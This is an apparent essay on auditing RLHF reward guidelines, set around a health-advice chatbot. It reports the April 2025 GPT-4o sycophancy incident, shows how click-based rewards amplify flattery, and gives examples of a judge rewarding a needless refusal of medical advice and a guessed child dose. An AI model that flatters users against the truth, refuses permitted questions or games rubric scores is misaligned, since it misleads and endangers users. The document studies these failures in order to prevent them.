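| Users feel respected | Users, the company | 4 | Judge's verdict, 20% | Survey (politeness) |
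| Nobody takes an unsafe dose | Users, children in their care | **empty** | **empty** | Dose questions |
| Nobody stays at home because of a false reassurance | Users | **empty** | **empty** | **empty** |
| A user in danger sees the urgent advice at once | Users | **empty** | **empty** | **empty** |
| Nobody has a risky test they don't need | Patients, clinic staff | **empty** | **empty** | **empty** |
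| Users know how far to trust the answer | Users | **empty** | **empty** | **empty** |

The row on doses has a test but no criterion. The company will therefore find out before release that its model recommends dangerous doses, but only after paying for training that did nothing to prevent it. The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had the same gaps as the rows on needless tests and urgent advice. They had no criterion against needless tests or against burying the decision under material nobody asked for.

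Most of the gaps call for absence-based criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues found to be scarce and hard to list. A table of goals partly avoids this problem. The goal "Nobody stays at home because of a false reassurance" covers every false reassurance, including ones no one has imagined. The auditor only has to notice that the table lists no criterion next to it.

An empty cell may be an omission, but someone has to confirm it. The company may use a separate filter to remove dangerous doses from the model's answers, or it may have decided that doses belong in another guideline. A quick way to check is to write an answer that earns full marks but defeats the goal. The answer that tells runners they can't get blood clots is an example, because it gives false reassurance.

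Full cells need checking too. The first row has no gaps, but advice to see a doctor "if the swelling lasts longer than six weeks" still satisfies criterion 3. A tick doesn't show how much a signal counts, so the table also gives the signal's share of the reward. The auditor should also read the table from right to left. If somebody adds the criterion "cites three sources" and it fits no row, either the criterion is useless or the list lacks a goal, perhaps that users can check what they read.

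### What goes missing when people label driving data

Requirements engineers have studied annotation guidelines directly, but in a different industry. Self-driving cars learn to recognise objects from images in which annotators have drawn boxes around pedestrians, vehicles and signs. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes about what goes wrong. From about 50 hours of conversation they drew up a list of 18 types of error. Seven of these concern consistency, five accuracy and six completeness. The completeness errors are the closest to the subject of an audit, although only some have a clear equivalent in reward labelling:

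| Completeness error | In driving data | Nearest equivalent for the health guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute omission | The label leaves out a property, such as whether something partly hides the pedestrian | No criterion records whether a dose is safe |
| Missing feedback loop | Teams can't adjust during annotation, so they repeat mistakes | Annotators notice invented doses and have nobody to tell |
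| Privacy and compliance omission | Teams drop sensitive images because they are unsure what the law allows | The guideline gives no rule for messages that contain someone's medical records |
| Edge-case omission | The guideline doesn't settle whether a pedestrian on a scooter is relevant | The guideline doesn't settle how to score a question about iron in spinach |
| Selection bias | Most images show sunny weather | Most prompts describe mild complaints |
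| Synchronisation issues | Camera and laser scanner put the same object in different places | None, except perhaps a judge that sees only part of a conversation |

"Completeness" is broader here than in requirements engineering, since it includes the mix of images and the process of reviewing them. Yet it excludes some obvious omissions. One expert recalled a list of object classes from the United States that didn't include trams, and Saeeda and colleagues classified this under accuracy, as a mismatch in the level of detail. An auditor who borrows their list of 18 types should therefore go through all of them.

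One of the consistency errors was that annotators often didn't know what the data was for. An expert reported that they say things like "If we knew what this was supposed to train for", and that they would do better work if they knew. In another account, requirements pass from the carmaker through several suppliers, and the instructions are incomplete or altered by the time they reach the annotators. The health company could easily have the same problem if its doctors write the goals, its engineers write the criteria and a contractor hires the annotators. An annotator who has seen only the criterion "lists warning signs" has no reason to report a false reassurance, but might do so after also seeing the goal behind it.

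The 18 types include only problems that came up often. The researchers started with 64 codes, or labels for problems that the experts mentioned, and dropped every code that came up three times or fewer. That makes sense for describing common practice, but the list is a poor guide to what matters most, because a rare error can be the worst one. The list also doesn't show how often any error occurs in actual data. Four practitioners later reviewed it and found it useful, and one compared it to the catalogues of possible failures that safety engineers keep.

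### DARS, a template for annotation requirements

An overlapping team has designed documents to prevent these errors. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, propose two of them. The people who need the data and the people who will label it fill in an Annotation Negotiation Card together before work begins. It has six fields, shown here with entries from the researchers' demonstration, an automatic emergency brake for city driving:

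1. **System and model objectives.** The car must brake for people in crowded streets, and missing anyone within 50 metres counts as a safety failure.
2. **Operational context and representation plan.** The system will run in dense city centres. At least 10% of the road users in the data must be wheelchair users, and at least 10% of the urban features must include glass storefronts.
3. **Ethical and legal constraints.** Faces and number plates must be blurred before annotators see an image.
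4. **Tooling, taxonomy and hand-off.** The card names the file format and defines every class, such as "pedestrian" and "rider".
5. **Quality assurance and feedback.** A team audits 10% of the work each week and discusses doubtful images with the annotators on a weekly call.
6. **Guideline governance.** One person owns the document, and every batch of labels records which version the annotators used.

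The other document is a set of requirements, each in the form "When [something occurs], in [a context], the annotator shall [do something], with [a constraint]". Each requirement also has a reason, a test for whether the annotator has met it, and a "vertical trace", which is a link to the field of the card that it serves. This makes a requirement without a purpose easy to spot.

Requirements cover three kinds of scenario. Standard scenarios cover ordinary cases, such as telling a pedestrian from a rider. Edge-case scenarios cover rare but valid cases, such as a person who appears only as a reflection in a shop window. Annotators should ignore these "ghosts" because they make the car brake unnecessarily. Exception scenarios cover material that shouldn't go through normal labelling, such as an image too blurry to read or one from a motorway, where this brake isn't meant to work.

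The three kinds translate well to the health guideline:

- **Standard:** When an answer recommends a medicine to an adult, the judge shall fail it unless the dose is within the range on the official label.
- **Edge case:** When the safe dose depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as pregnancy, the judge shall pass only answers that ask about it or give the dose for each case.
- **Exception:** When the message describes no symptom, as with the spinach question, the annotator shall flag it and leave it out of the training data.

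All three could trace back to rows of the company's table, and whoever writes them must make decisions that "gives a safe dose" would leave to the judge.

The evidence for DARS is thin so far. Peng and colleagues judged which parts of their documents would address each of the 44 root causes behind the 18 error types, and found that at least one cause of every error type was covered. By their count, the card addresses 29 of the causes and the individual requirements address 18, with some overlap. If that is right, most labelling errors start with people who never agreed on the task, and an early conversation would help more than better wording of single rules. But this is the designers' own judgement of what DARS ought to do, and two of them also worked on the list of errors. No annotation team has yet used DARS in a trial that counted errors before and after, which Peng and colleagues name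 as future work.

Their demonstration also leaves a gap between two of its definitions. It defines a pedestrian as a live person "on foot (walking, running, standing)" and a rider as a person on a vehicle such as a bike, e-scooter or skateboard. Somebody sitting on the kerb or lying in the road after a fall fits neither definition, although the braking system must detect them too. The researchers say they simplified the case, and a real project might have caught this. Still, the example shows that people can write the definitions a template requires without noticing what those definitions leave out. Finding the omissions takes a systematic check of cases, which is the next step of the audit.

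Objectives, quotas, owners, version numbers and trace links should carry over to reward labels with little change. Sensor calibration doesn't carry over, and neither do acceptance tests that measure how closely two boxes overlap. A more fundamental difference is that training changes a policy's answers in response to the reward, whereas pedestrians don't change their appearance in response to labels. A sample that represented the policy's answers well at the start of training may not after a few hundred steps, so the representation plan for the health guideline would need fresh samples throughout training.

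### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good judgement.

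OpenAI had written down the opposite goal. The Model Spec from two weeks earlier has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", which says that "the assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them", so the goal cell was filled. We don't know what belongs in the criterion cell, because OpenAI hasn't published the criteria behind its rewards. The reward cell had an entry, because the company says its "primary reward signal" had been holding sycophancy in check. The release test cell was empty. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, and its expert testers weren't explicitly told to look for it.

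On one reading, then, nobody turned this goal into tests. In February 2025, when it published an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI said it was gathering prompts to test how well models followed each principle. But two months later, the release process still had no test for this goal.

The alternative reading is that the reward was at fault. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary signal, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, had said more simply that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

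An invented example shows how this can happen without any criterion going missing. A user writes that a swollen calf is surely just a strain. Under an improved health guideline, an answer that corrects the user scores 0.9 and one that agrees scores 0.7. Users give a thumbs-up to 50% of corrections and 80% of agreements. If the clicks make up a share $w$ of the reward, the two answers earn

$$r_{\text{correct}} = 0.9(1-w) + 0.5w, \qquad r_{\text{agree}} = 0.7(1-w) + 0.8w.$$

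Agreement earns more as soon as $w$ exceeds 0.4. The guideline is the same on both sides of that line.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what training then does in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume that training finds the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model, where $\beta$ sets how strongly it favours reward. Training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to total 1. In the example, this multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{\beta (r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})}$. Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time and $\beta$ is 10. Agreement falls to about 3% if the reward excludes clicks, but rises to 29% if clicks make up half the reward, even though agreeing then earns only 0.05 more than correcting.

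Rewards vary within each group of answers, so the general result is more complicated. When training optimizes only weakly for reward, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers earn more on average. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can be enough to raise it. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments. They show that the smallest correction that stops the increase is a penalty for agreeing with a false belief. In a guideline, that penalty would be an absence-based criterion, so a team can fix a badly weighted signal by adding a criterion even if a missing criterion didn't cause the problem.

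A badly weighted signal can explain why the model became more sycophantic, and the missing test helps explain why OpenAI released it anyway. The evidence for the signal is limited, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and has not published a comparison with a model trained without the clicks. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, also report that teams at OpenAI blamed the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. But they add that the March version, which OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. The new click signal arrived only with the April update, so it can't be the whole explanation. A test for sycophancy could have shown the problem in March, whatever its cause.

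Even a test might not have stopped the release. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version anyway because it had scored well and users had liked it in a trial. The company has since said that it will treat such behaviour as grounds to block a launch, even when the numbers look good. A test is of little use if nobody has to act on the result, so the last column of a traceability table should specify what happens when a model fails.

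Hindsight also makes the empty cell look more conspicuous than it was. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test suite that OpenAI later built, in which each prompt tests one of 225 clauses identified in the Model Spec. A table with a row for each clause would have had many gaps in April 2025, and OpenAI could not have determined from the table alone that it should address flattery first.

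The suite has 596 prompts, or between two and three per clause. A judge model scores each response from 1 to 7, and only 6 and 7 count as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much later model, on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since they don't reflect how much each clause matters. Outsiders can build such links too. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) automatically turned more than 100 statements from developers' published documents into test prompts for 16 models, and found consistency gaps of up to 20%. Both projects link goals to tests without covering the reward, so they can show that a model breaks a rule but not whether its training ever rewarded following it.

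Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, suggests that developers report an evaluation for every behaviour in their specification or explain why they have none. Such explanations are also useful in an internal table, because they distinguish gaps that somebody has accepted from gaps that nobody has noticed. Chan also warns that pressure to show good results could lead developers to word behaviours vaguely or leave out the difficult ones. The same could happen at the health company, because the easiest way to get rid of an empty row is to delete the goal. Whoever fills in the cells should therefore not also control the list of goals.

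### Whose goals count

Stakeholders disagree about the goals that the table so far treats as settled, and annotators disagree too. Whether the annotators' disagreement is a problem depends on what the company wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they supply information about something the designers don't decide, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, they have a right to settle the question because they represent the public.

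InstructGPT was mostly a case of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them. Choosing annotators this way is reasonable under extension, but it would defeat the purpose if the annotators were there to represent anyone else.

Applied to the health guideline, Coyne's distinctions give different answers for different criteria:

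| Role | Example | Suitable annotators | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Is the answer laid out as the company wants? | People who judge as the designers would | An unclear or missing instruction, or a labelling error |
| Evidence about facts | Is this dose safe? | Pharmacists and doctors | A labelling error or a hard question |
| Evidence about a community | Would users find this answer rude? | A representative sample of users | Users differ, and the spread is part of the result |
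| Authority | Should the model discuss assisted dying when a user asks? | A random, representative group of the public | People differ, and the group needs a fair way to decide |

When the aim is to learn what a community thinks, Coyne recommends keeping the proportion of people who gave each answer. If 60 of 100 representative users find an answer polite, a majority vote would label it polite and discard the views of the other 40. Training those users to agree or removing the outliers would also make the labels worse. Disagreement points to a missing criterion only when annotators are supposed to apply the same standard.

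Guidelines often don't specify whose standard annotators should apply. Coyne's example is InstructGPT's instruction to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could take "harmless" to mean harmless according to company policy, to the annotator or to most people. If annotators choose different readings, their labels answer different questions, and Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why agreement in such projects is often low. The health guideline could easily fix this by asking "Would most users find this rude?" instead of "Is the response polite?", and the traceability table could record the annotators' role in each row.

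Authority is harder to arrange, because a lone annotator has no right to decide how a model treats millions of people. In Coyne's view, a group can gain that right only if it is random or representative and the company agrees to be bound by its decisions. OpenAI's pilot studies, in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, don't meet these conditions. OpenAI said the studies influenced some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Coyne also does not say how to weigh goals set by different groups, only that someone has to decide which role applies to that question too.

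The thumbs-up clicks on GPT-4o are decent evidence of what users like, but they don't suit the other roles. They are poor evidence of whether an answer is true, since a user with a false belief may well reward an answer that shares it. They also have no authority, because the people who click are not a representative sample and nobody has told them that they are deciding how the model will treat everyone else. In the health company's table, the clicks could reasonably be used for the goal that users feel respected, but not for the row on false reassurance.

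## Checking the document for cases it does not decide

A guideline can have a criterion for every goal in the company's table and still leave it unclear how the judge should assess some answers, as with the question about iron in spinach. Engineers who specify control software have searched for undecided cases since the 1980s, because nobody can predict what an aircraft's computer will do in one. Their checks need little more than the document, so an auditor can run them before anyone labels a response.

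### Completeness criteria from control software

In the mid-1980s, Matthew Jaffe, Nancy Leveson and their colleagues Heimdahl and Melhart began a list of criteria for finding missing, incorrect and ambiguous requirements. The list had 26 entries at first, and by 2000 Leveson put the number at about 60. Many of the additions concerned operators who lose track of which mode a system is in.

The criteria come from control theory and from past accidents. In a control loop, such as a thermostat and a boiler, a sensor measures some process, a controller compares the measurement with what it should be, and an actuator changes the process. Jaffe and Leveson's team described the controller as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the conditions that move it between them. For each part of the state machine, they worked out what a specification must settle. Some criteria require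 the specification to cover startup, shutdown and changes of mode, for example, because most accidents happen then.

Training on a reward is also a loop, with the judge as the sensor and the policy as the process. Many of the criteria therefore have an equivalent in labelling. A plain-English version by Lutz, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, reduces them to 16 questions. Some have no use here, such as the one about disabled interrupts, but these six translate well:

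| Question about control software | Question about the health guideline | A gap it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a response to out-of-range values for every input? | Is there a rule for responses of an unexpected kind? | The response breaks off in the middle of a sentence |
| How old can an input be before the software must ignore it? | How recent must medical advice be? | The judge accepts a treatment that doctors have since abandoned |
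| Does the software use all the data from its sensors? | Does some criterion use each thing the judge can see? | The user mentions being pregnant, and no criterion takes account of it |
| Can data from before startup affect the software? | Do earlier messages count? | The response repeats advice that the user has already tried |
| Can the software reach every mode? | Can every label occur? | The labelling form has a box for "unsafe", and no rule tells anyone when to tick it |
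| Does the software compare the real effects of its outputs with the predicted ones? | Does anyone compare the trained model with what the reward was meant to produce? | Scores rise and nobody reads the answers |

The question about unused data is probably the most valuable. Lutz's version adds that unused sensor data probably means somebody has left out a required function. An auditor can apply the question almost mechanically, by listing each item in the judge's input and looking for a criterion that depends on it.

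Other gaps come to light when an auditor reasons from the criteria already there. Jaffe and Leveson (1989), in *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification*, give the example of a system that alerts an air traffic controller when an aircraft is too low. It probably also needs to report when the aircraft is back at a safe height. They write each requirement as a two-way condition:

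$$\text{trigger} \Leftrightarrow \text{output}$$

The output must occur when the trigger does, and must not occur otherwise. Presence-based criteria usually state only the first half of this rule. Criterion 3 rewards saying when to see a doctor, but nothing in the guideline penalizes sending someone with hiccups to the emergency department. By writing out the second half of each criterion, the auditor can find absence-based criteria that are otherwise hard to think of. For "names likely causes", the second half is "does not present an unlikely cause as likely". The auditor can't use this method to catch the invented dose of aspirin, though, because no criterion mentions medicines and so there is no first half to start from.

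Engineers have used the full criteria on radar systems and the Japanese module of the space station, and medical device reviewers have adopted them. Leveson reports that industry found them very useful but difficult to apply as a checklist. Experiments on American and Japanese spacecraft supported them, although she gives no detection rates. None of this evidence involves labelling guidelines, so the translations in the table are suggestions that a company would have to test.

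### Three rules for covering every case

Three of the criteria are rules for what Leveson calls robustness, the ability of software to respond sensibly when its surroundings don't behave as expected.

The first rule is that every state must have a defined behaviour for every possible input. In labelling, the inputs are pairs of messages and responses, and the state is whatever else affects the verdict, such as how far the conversation has gone. For example, asking for a child's age is sensible in a first reply but irritating in a third if the parent has already given it twice. To apply the rule, the auditor lists the possible kinds of response, including an empty one, one in the wrong language and one that answers a photograph of a rash, and looks up the verdict for each. It would also make sense to include conversations that change suddenly, such as a chat about recipes in which the user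 mentions chest pain, because accidents cluster around changes of mode.

The second rule is that the conditions leading out of each state must together cover all possibilities. If $C_1, \dots, C_n$ are the conditions, then

$$C_1 \lor C_2 \lor \dots \lor C_n$$

must always be true, where $\lor$ means "or". Jaffe and Leveson use the example of software with a requirement for readings above 5. It also needs one for readings of 5 or below, and another for when no reading arrives at all. A labelling guideline might give full marks to an answer with no medical errors and none to an answer with two or more. An answer with exactly one error falls between them. The person sitting on the kerb, who was neither a pedestrian nor a rider in the driving-data template, fell through a gap of the same kind.

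The third rule requires a defined behaviour for when no input arrives within a given time. Applied literally, it covers a judge that crashes or returns something unreadable, because the training program must still receive a number. The rule matters more when a judge looks for evidence about a claim and finds none. Based on Lutz's questions about timeouts, a rule for such claims should specify how long to search, which sources to use, what verdict to record when the time is up, and what happens if the evidence turns up afterwards.

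How the judge treats claims it can't check affects what the policy learns. Suppose it passes them all, except for a share $q$ that it sends to a doctor, who has time to investigate and finds half of them false. An uncheckable claim then earns $1 - 0.5q$ on average, while a checkable one earns 0.9 if 90% of the policy's checkable claims are true. The policy therefore earns more from uncheckable claims unless the doctor sees at least 20% of them. Failing every uncheckable claim removes that incentive, but it also penalises true statements about rare diseases. Leaving responses with uncheckable claims out of the training data avoids both problems, but then training doesn't discourage those claims.

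Undecided cases are harder to notice in labelling than in software. A program may crash or freeze when it reaches one, but a judge instructed to return 1 or 0 will nearly always do so, and the result looks like any other verdict.

### A decision table for the health guideline

A decision table makes these cases visible. Its writer picks a few yes/no conditions, lists every combination and enters a verdict for each. Three conditions give $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and these three seem a reasonable start for health questions:

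- The question can be answered from what the user has provided.
- The response answers it.
- The judge can check the response's claims with the sources and time available. A response that makes no claims counts as a yes.

In the table below, the answerable question comes from the user with the swollen calf, who wants to know what to do. The unanswerable one comes from a parent who asks how much paracetamol to give a daughter with a fever but doesn't mention her age or weight.

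| Answerable? | Answered? | Checkable? | Example of a response | What the guideline leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Names likely causes and advises seeing a doctor today | This is the case its writers had in mind |
| Yes | Yes | No | Gives the same advice and cites an unpublished trial on airline passengers | Whether the claim about the trial counts for the response, against it or not at all |
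| Yes | No | Yes | "I can't give medical advice. Please see a doctor if you're worried." | Whether a needless refusal can earn marks |
| Yes | No | No | Recommends a herbal cream that surgeons supposedly use in private | Whether claims matter when they are beside the point |
| No | Yes | Yes | Gives the dose printed on the packet for a ten-year-old | Whether a response may assume an age |
| No | Yes | No | Says the girl has an ordinary cold and half a tablet will be fine | Whether a guess counts as an answer |
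| No | No | Yes | Asks for her age and weight | Whether asking can earn the marks that an answer would |
| No | No | No | Asks for her age and adds that her own clinic advises against paracetamol | Whether a good question makes up for an unsupported claim |

The judge will still score all eight, and some of the scores are bad. The refusal gets 0.6 because it mentions a doctor, is polite and is clearly laid out. The short, true answer about the calf gets no more than that, although it is far more useful. The reply that only asks for the girl's age and weight gets 0.4, for politeness and layout. A reply that assumes she is ten can add causes, warning signs and advice about doctors and get 1.0. Training on these scores teaches the policy to guess, and if the girl is two, the dose could be dangerous.

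These scores result from applying criteria for one situation to seven others, and nobody at the company chose them. Whoever owns the list of goals should fill in the verdicts, and sometimes the goals already determine them. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a confident wrong one, which favours asking for the girl's age over guessing it.

A team may believe that some combinations can't occur. For example, if its judge can search the medical literature, the team may expect to check every claim. Jaffe and Leveson recommend writing such assumptions down even when they look safe. An input line with a slow modem can't deliver data too fast for the software, but somebody may later install a faster modem. Similarly, the health company might switch to a cheaper judge without a search tool. If the table has no row for uncheckable claims, the team may forget that the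 guideline relied on the old judge's search tool.

The choice of conditions limits what the table can reveal. The spinach question can be answered, a response may well answer it, and the judge can look up how much iron spinach contains, so it belongs in the first row. That row looked settled, but "names likely causes" does not apply to the spinach question. Adding the condition "the message describes a symptom" separates it from the calf example but increases the table from 8 rows to 16. Ten conditions would require 1,024 rows. The auditor can merge rows where the answer to one condition should not change the verdict, but somebody still has to think of the conditions.

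### How well people find omissions by reading

The usual way to find what a table leaves out is to ask several people to read the document. They can read freely, work through a shared checklist or each follow a different procedure. In the 1990s, software engineers ran controlled experiments to see which method works best.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, describe two runs of an experiment with a total of 48 graduate students and a third with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. Teams of three inspected specifications for a water-level monitor, with 42 known faults, and a car's cruise control, with 26. The researchers hadn't planted any of the faults. Each person read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to list the faults they had found.

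Teams used one of three methods. Free readers had a list of fault types, half of which were omissions, such as missing functions or performance requirements. Checklist readers also had detailed questions drawn from industrial checklists. In scenario reading, each team member followed a written procedure for finding a different class of fault. One looked for data that the document described inconsistently, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

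Professional teams that used scenarios found 38% of the faults on average, while the other professional teams found 21%. Students found 51% with scenarios and 35% without. Checklists did no better than free reading, and professionals who used them did worse, finding about 16% of the faults compared with about 26% for free reading. A checklist may have narrowed their attention, as the pruned fault trees did, but the experiment didn't test this.

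The meetings didn't help. Among the professionals, teams found 5.0% of the faults for the first time during discussion, but failed to record 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suggest that people may have been talked out of a correct finding or forgotten how they reached it.

In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) independently repeated the experiment with the original materials. They found no evidence that scenarios worked better, but confirmed that meetings did not raise the detection rate. The result for professionals is also weak because it rests on only four inspections per method. The detection rates combine omissions with other faults, so they don't show how many omissions the teams found.

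In a related technique, each reviewer reads as a tester, a developer or a user. *The empirical investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) assumed that different roles would together uncover a wider range of defects. However, an experiment in *Are the perspectives really different* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) suggests that a combination of perspectives may cover no more defects than a single one. Reviewers may not need step-by-step procedures either. *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection* (Lanubile and Calefato, 2004) compared step-by-step scenarios with short checklists written for the same perspectives, in an experiment with 43 graduate students. It found no evidence of a difference in effectiveness or efficiency, and the students preferred the checklists.

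There is no strong reason to buy or build an elaborate reading method for labelling guidelines, but giving each reader a separate job takes little effort and worked in one set of experiments. For the health guideline, one reader could look for every "if" that lacks an "otherwise". Another could list what the judge sees and check that a criterion uses each item. A third could ask when each presence-based criterion would give undeserved credit. The company should keep the readers' individual notes, since a finding can be lost in a meeting. It should also treat a report of no faults as only weak evidence that there are none, because even the professionals with the best method missed about six faults in ten.

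### Language models as completeness checkers

A company with thousands of rubrics will want a language model to check them. Two kinds of experiment show how well a model is likely to do this. One tests whether models notice when a single requirement lacks something it needs, and the other tests whether they notice when a whole category of requirements is missing.

The best evidence on single requirements comes from *Two Truths and A Lie* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models each assessed 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station 100 times. Three experts had already agreed on the defects, using criteria from the International Council on Systems Engineering. In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the defects of all kinds and raised false alarms in 11% of the cases where the experts found no defect. GPT-5 found 47%, with 24% false alarms.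 Newer models weren't always better; GPT-5.5 found only 30%.

The team's next paper, *MARQ* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026), tests newer models on the same requirements. Claude Opus 5 found 63% of the defects, nearly twice as many as Opus 4.7, but its false alarms rose to 26%. When the researchers added rules to the instructions explaining how experts apply each criterion, Opus 5 found 83% of the defects and its false alarms fell to 11%. With the same rules, GPT-5.6 Sol went from finding 65% to 90%, but its false alarms rose from 34% to 41%.

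The results for the criterion called "complete" are less encouraging. These are the medians over 100 runs:

| Model | Misses without rules | False alarms without rules | Misses with rules | False alarms with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In a typical run, GPT-5.6 Sol called all 13 requirements incomplete. It therefore missed no real defects, but it could have got the same result without reading the requirements, and most of its flags were false alarms. The reported percentages imply that only two requirements were actually incomplete. The expert rules made Opus 5 much more selective, but it then typically missed one of those two. In some runs it found both, and in others neither. Some of the overall improvement may also reflect the experts' particular way of reading the criteria, since the same panel produced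 both the rules and the answer key.

Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can find a missing criterion, because "complete" here means that a requirement includes all the details it needs. A model might correctly flag that "says when to see a doctor" gives no time limit but still miss that the guideline has no criterion on doses.

In *Ask the Peers*, Parveen, Akbari and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-5.1 could detect missing categories of requirements. They took specifications from 88 software projects and deleted one to three categories from each, such as all the security requirements. GPT-5.1 then ranked 11 categories by how likely they were to be missing. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a deleted category ranks above one that the researchers did not delete. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

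With only the text of the specification, GPT-5.1 scored 0.71. The researchers then also told it how many requirements similar projects had in each category, and it scored 0.88. But simple arithmetic on those counts did equally well without a language model. For a category $c$, the formula is

$$S(c) = \frac{\text{average count in similar projects} - \text{count in this project}}{\text{standard deviation of the counts in similar projects}}.$$

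Suppose the health company has 20 other guidelines that average 3 criteria on factual accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1. The health guideline has none, so accuracy scores 3. The health guideline has one criterion on politeness, which matches the average of the others, so politeness scores 0. The auditor therefore puts accuracy at the top of the list.

In the same study, 76% of the deleted categories appeared in the model's top five when it used the text alone, so an auditor who checked only those five would miss about a quarter. Adding the counts from similar projects raised the figure to 93%. Since no project had lost more than three categories, at least two of the five were always false alarms.

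In a second test, on 48 projects, the researchers cut a category to below its usual size but left at least one requirement in it, which made the gap much harder to detect. GPT-5.1 scored 0.49 from the text alone, no better than guessing. It scored 0.64 when given counts from similar projects, and the arithmetic alone scored 0.73. Parveen and colleagues explain that a reader can tell from a specification whether it covers a topic, but not whether the coverage is unusually thin. This is a problem for reward labelling, where a criterion against false statements may be present but carry little weight. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and a stronger model may better estimate what specifications normally contain.

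Comparing a document with similar ones can miss a gap that they all share. Suppose the company's other guidelines average only 0.2 criteria on accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The health guideline's score for accuracy is then 0.5, so the gap is hard to notice. A new rubric with hardly any absence-based criteria would look normal beside the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. Parveen and colleagues found a related pattern in software. The fewer requirements similar projects had in a category, the harder it generally was to tell when someone had removed that category.

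For now, a model is best used to suggest possible gaps in the document, with a person deciding which ones are real. The model should be given other guidelines for comparison and run several times, because its results vary a lot between runs.

### Why a guideline can pass every check and still lack a criterion

A guideline can be internally complete and almost useless. For example, it might have only two rules: a polite response earns 1, and every other response earns 0, including any whose politeness the judge can't determine. This guideline gives a verdict for every input, its conditions cover all possibilities, and it has a rule for missing evidence. Jaffe and Leveson similarly note that a set of only two software requirements can pass the logical test. A writer can make any guideline pass by adding "everything else scores 0" to the end, so an auditor should be suspicious of such catch-all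 rules.

The test becomes more demanding as a document makes more distinctions. A reader who sees a rule about doses for adults can ask about doses for children, but would have no reason to ask about doses after reading a rule about politeness. Jaffe and Leveson call the requirements at the start of this process the kernel, and nobody can derive one of them from the others. For example, an autopilot may or may not control the throttle as well as the wings and tail. If its specification omits the throttle but is otherwise flawless, only someone who knows what the aircraft's designers intended can tell that the throttle is missing.

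The answer that wrongly reassures runners shows the same limit in the decision table. The question can be answered, the response answers it, and a judge could easily check the claim that people who exercise don't get blood clots. The response therefore falls in the first row, the only one for which the company had written criteria, and earns 1.0. Writing criteria for the other seven rows would not change that score. The table shows whether each combination of conditions has a verdict, but not whether the verdict is right. Two responses that match on all three conditions fall in the same row even if one is true and the other is false.

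Engineers meet this problem when they move software to a new place. According to Jaffe and Leveson, air traffic control software written for the United States folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian, because the designers hadn't allowed for zero longitude. If somebody had written down "all longitudes are west", engineers applying the rule about covering every case would have asked about other longitudes. Nobody had, so they couldn't apply the rule to that assumption. Someone in Britain could have pointed out the problem by looking at a map. Similarly, a doctor who has treated a runner with a blood clot knows something that checking the health guideline won't reveal.

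## Second source of criteria: working back from harms

A doctor who has treated such a runner can explain what the runner believed, what happened next and which advice would have helped. Safety engineers have methods for working back from an unwanted outcome to the conditions that could cause it, then writing a requirement to guard against each condition. An auditor can do the same for the health guideline without starting from its five criteria.

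### Why engineers start from hazards

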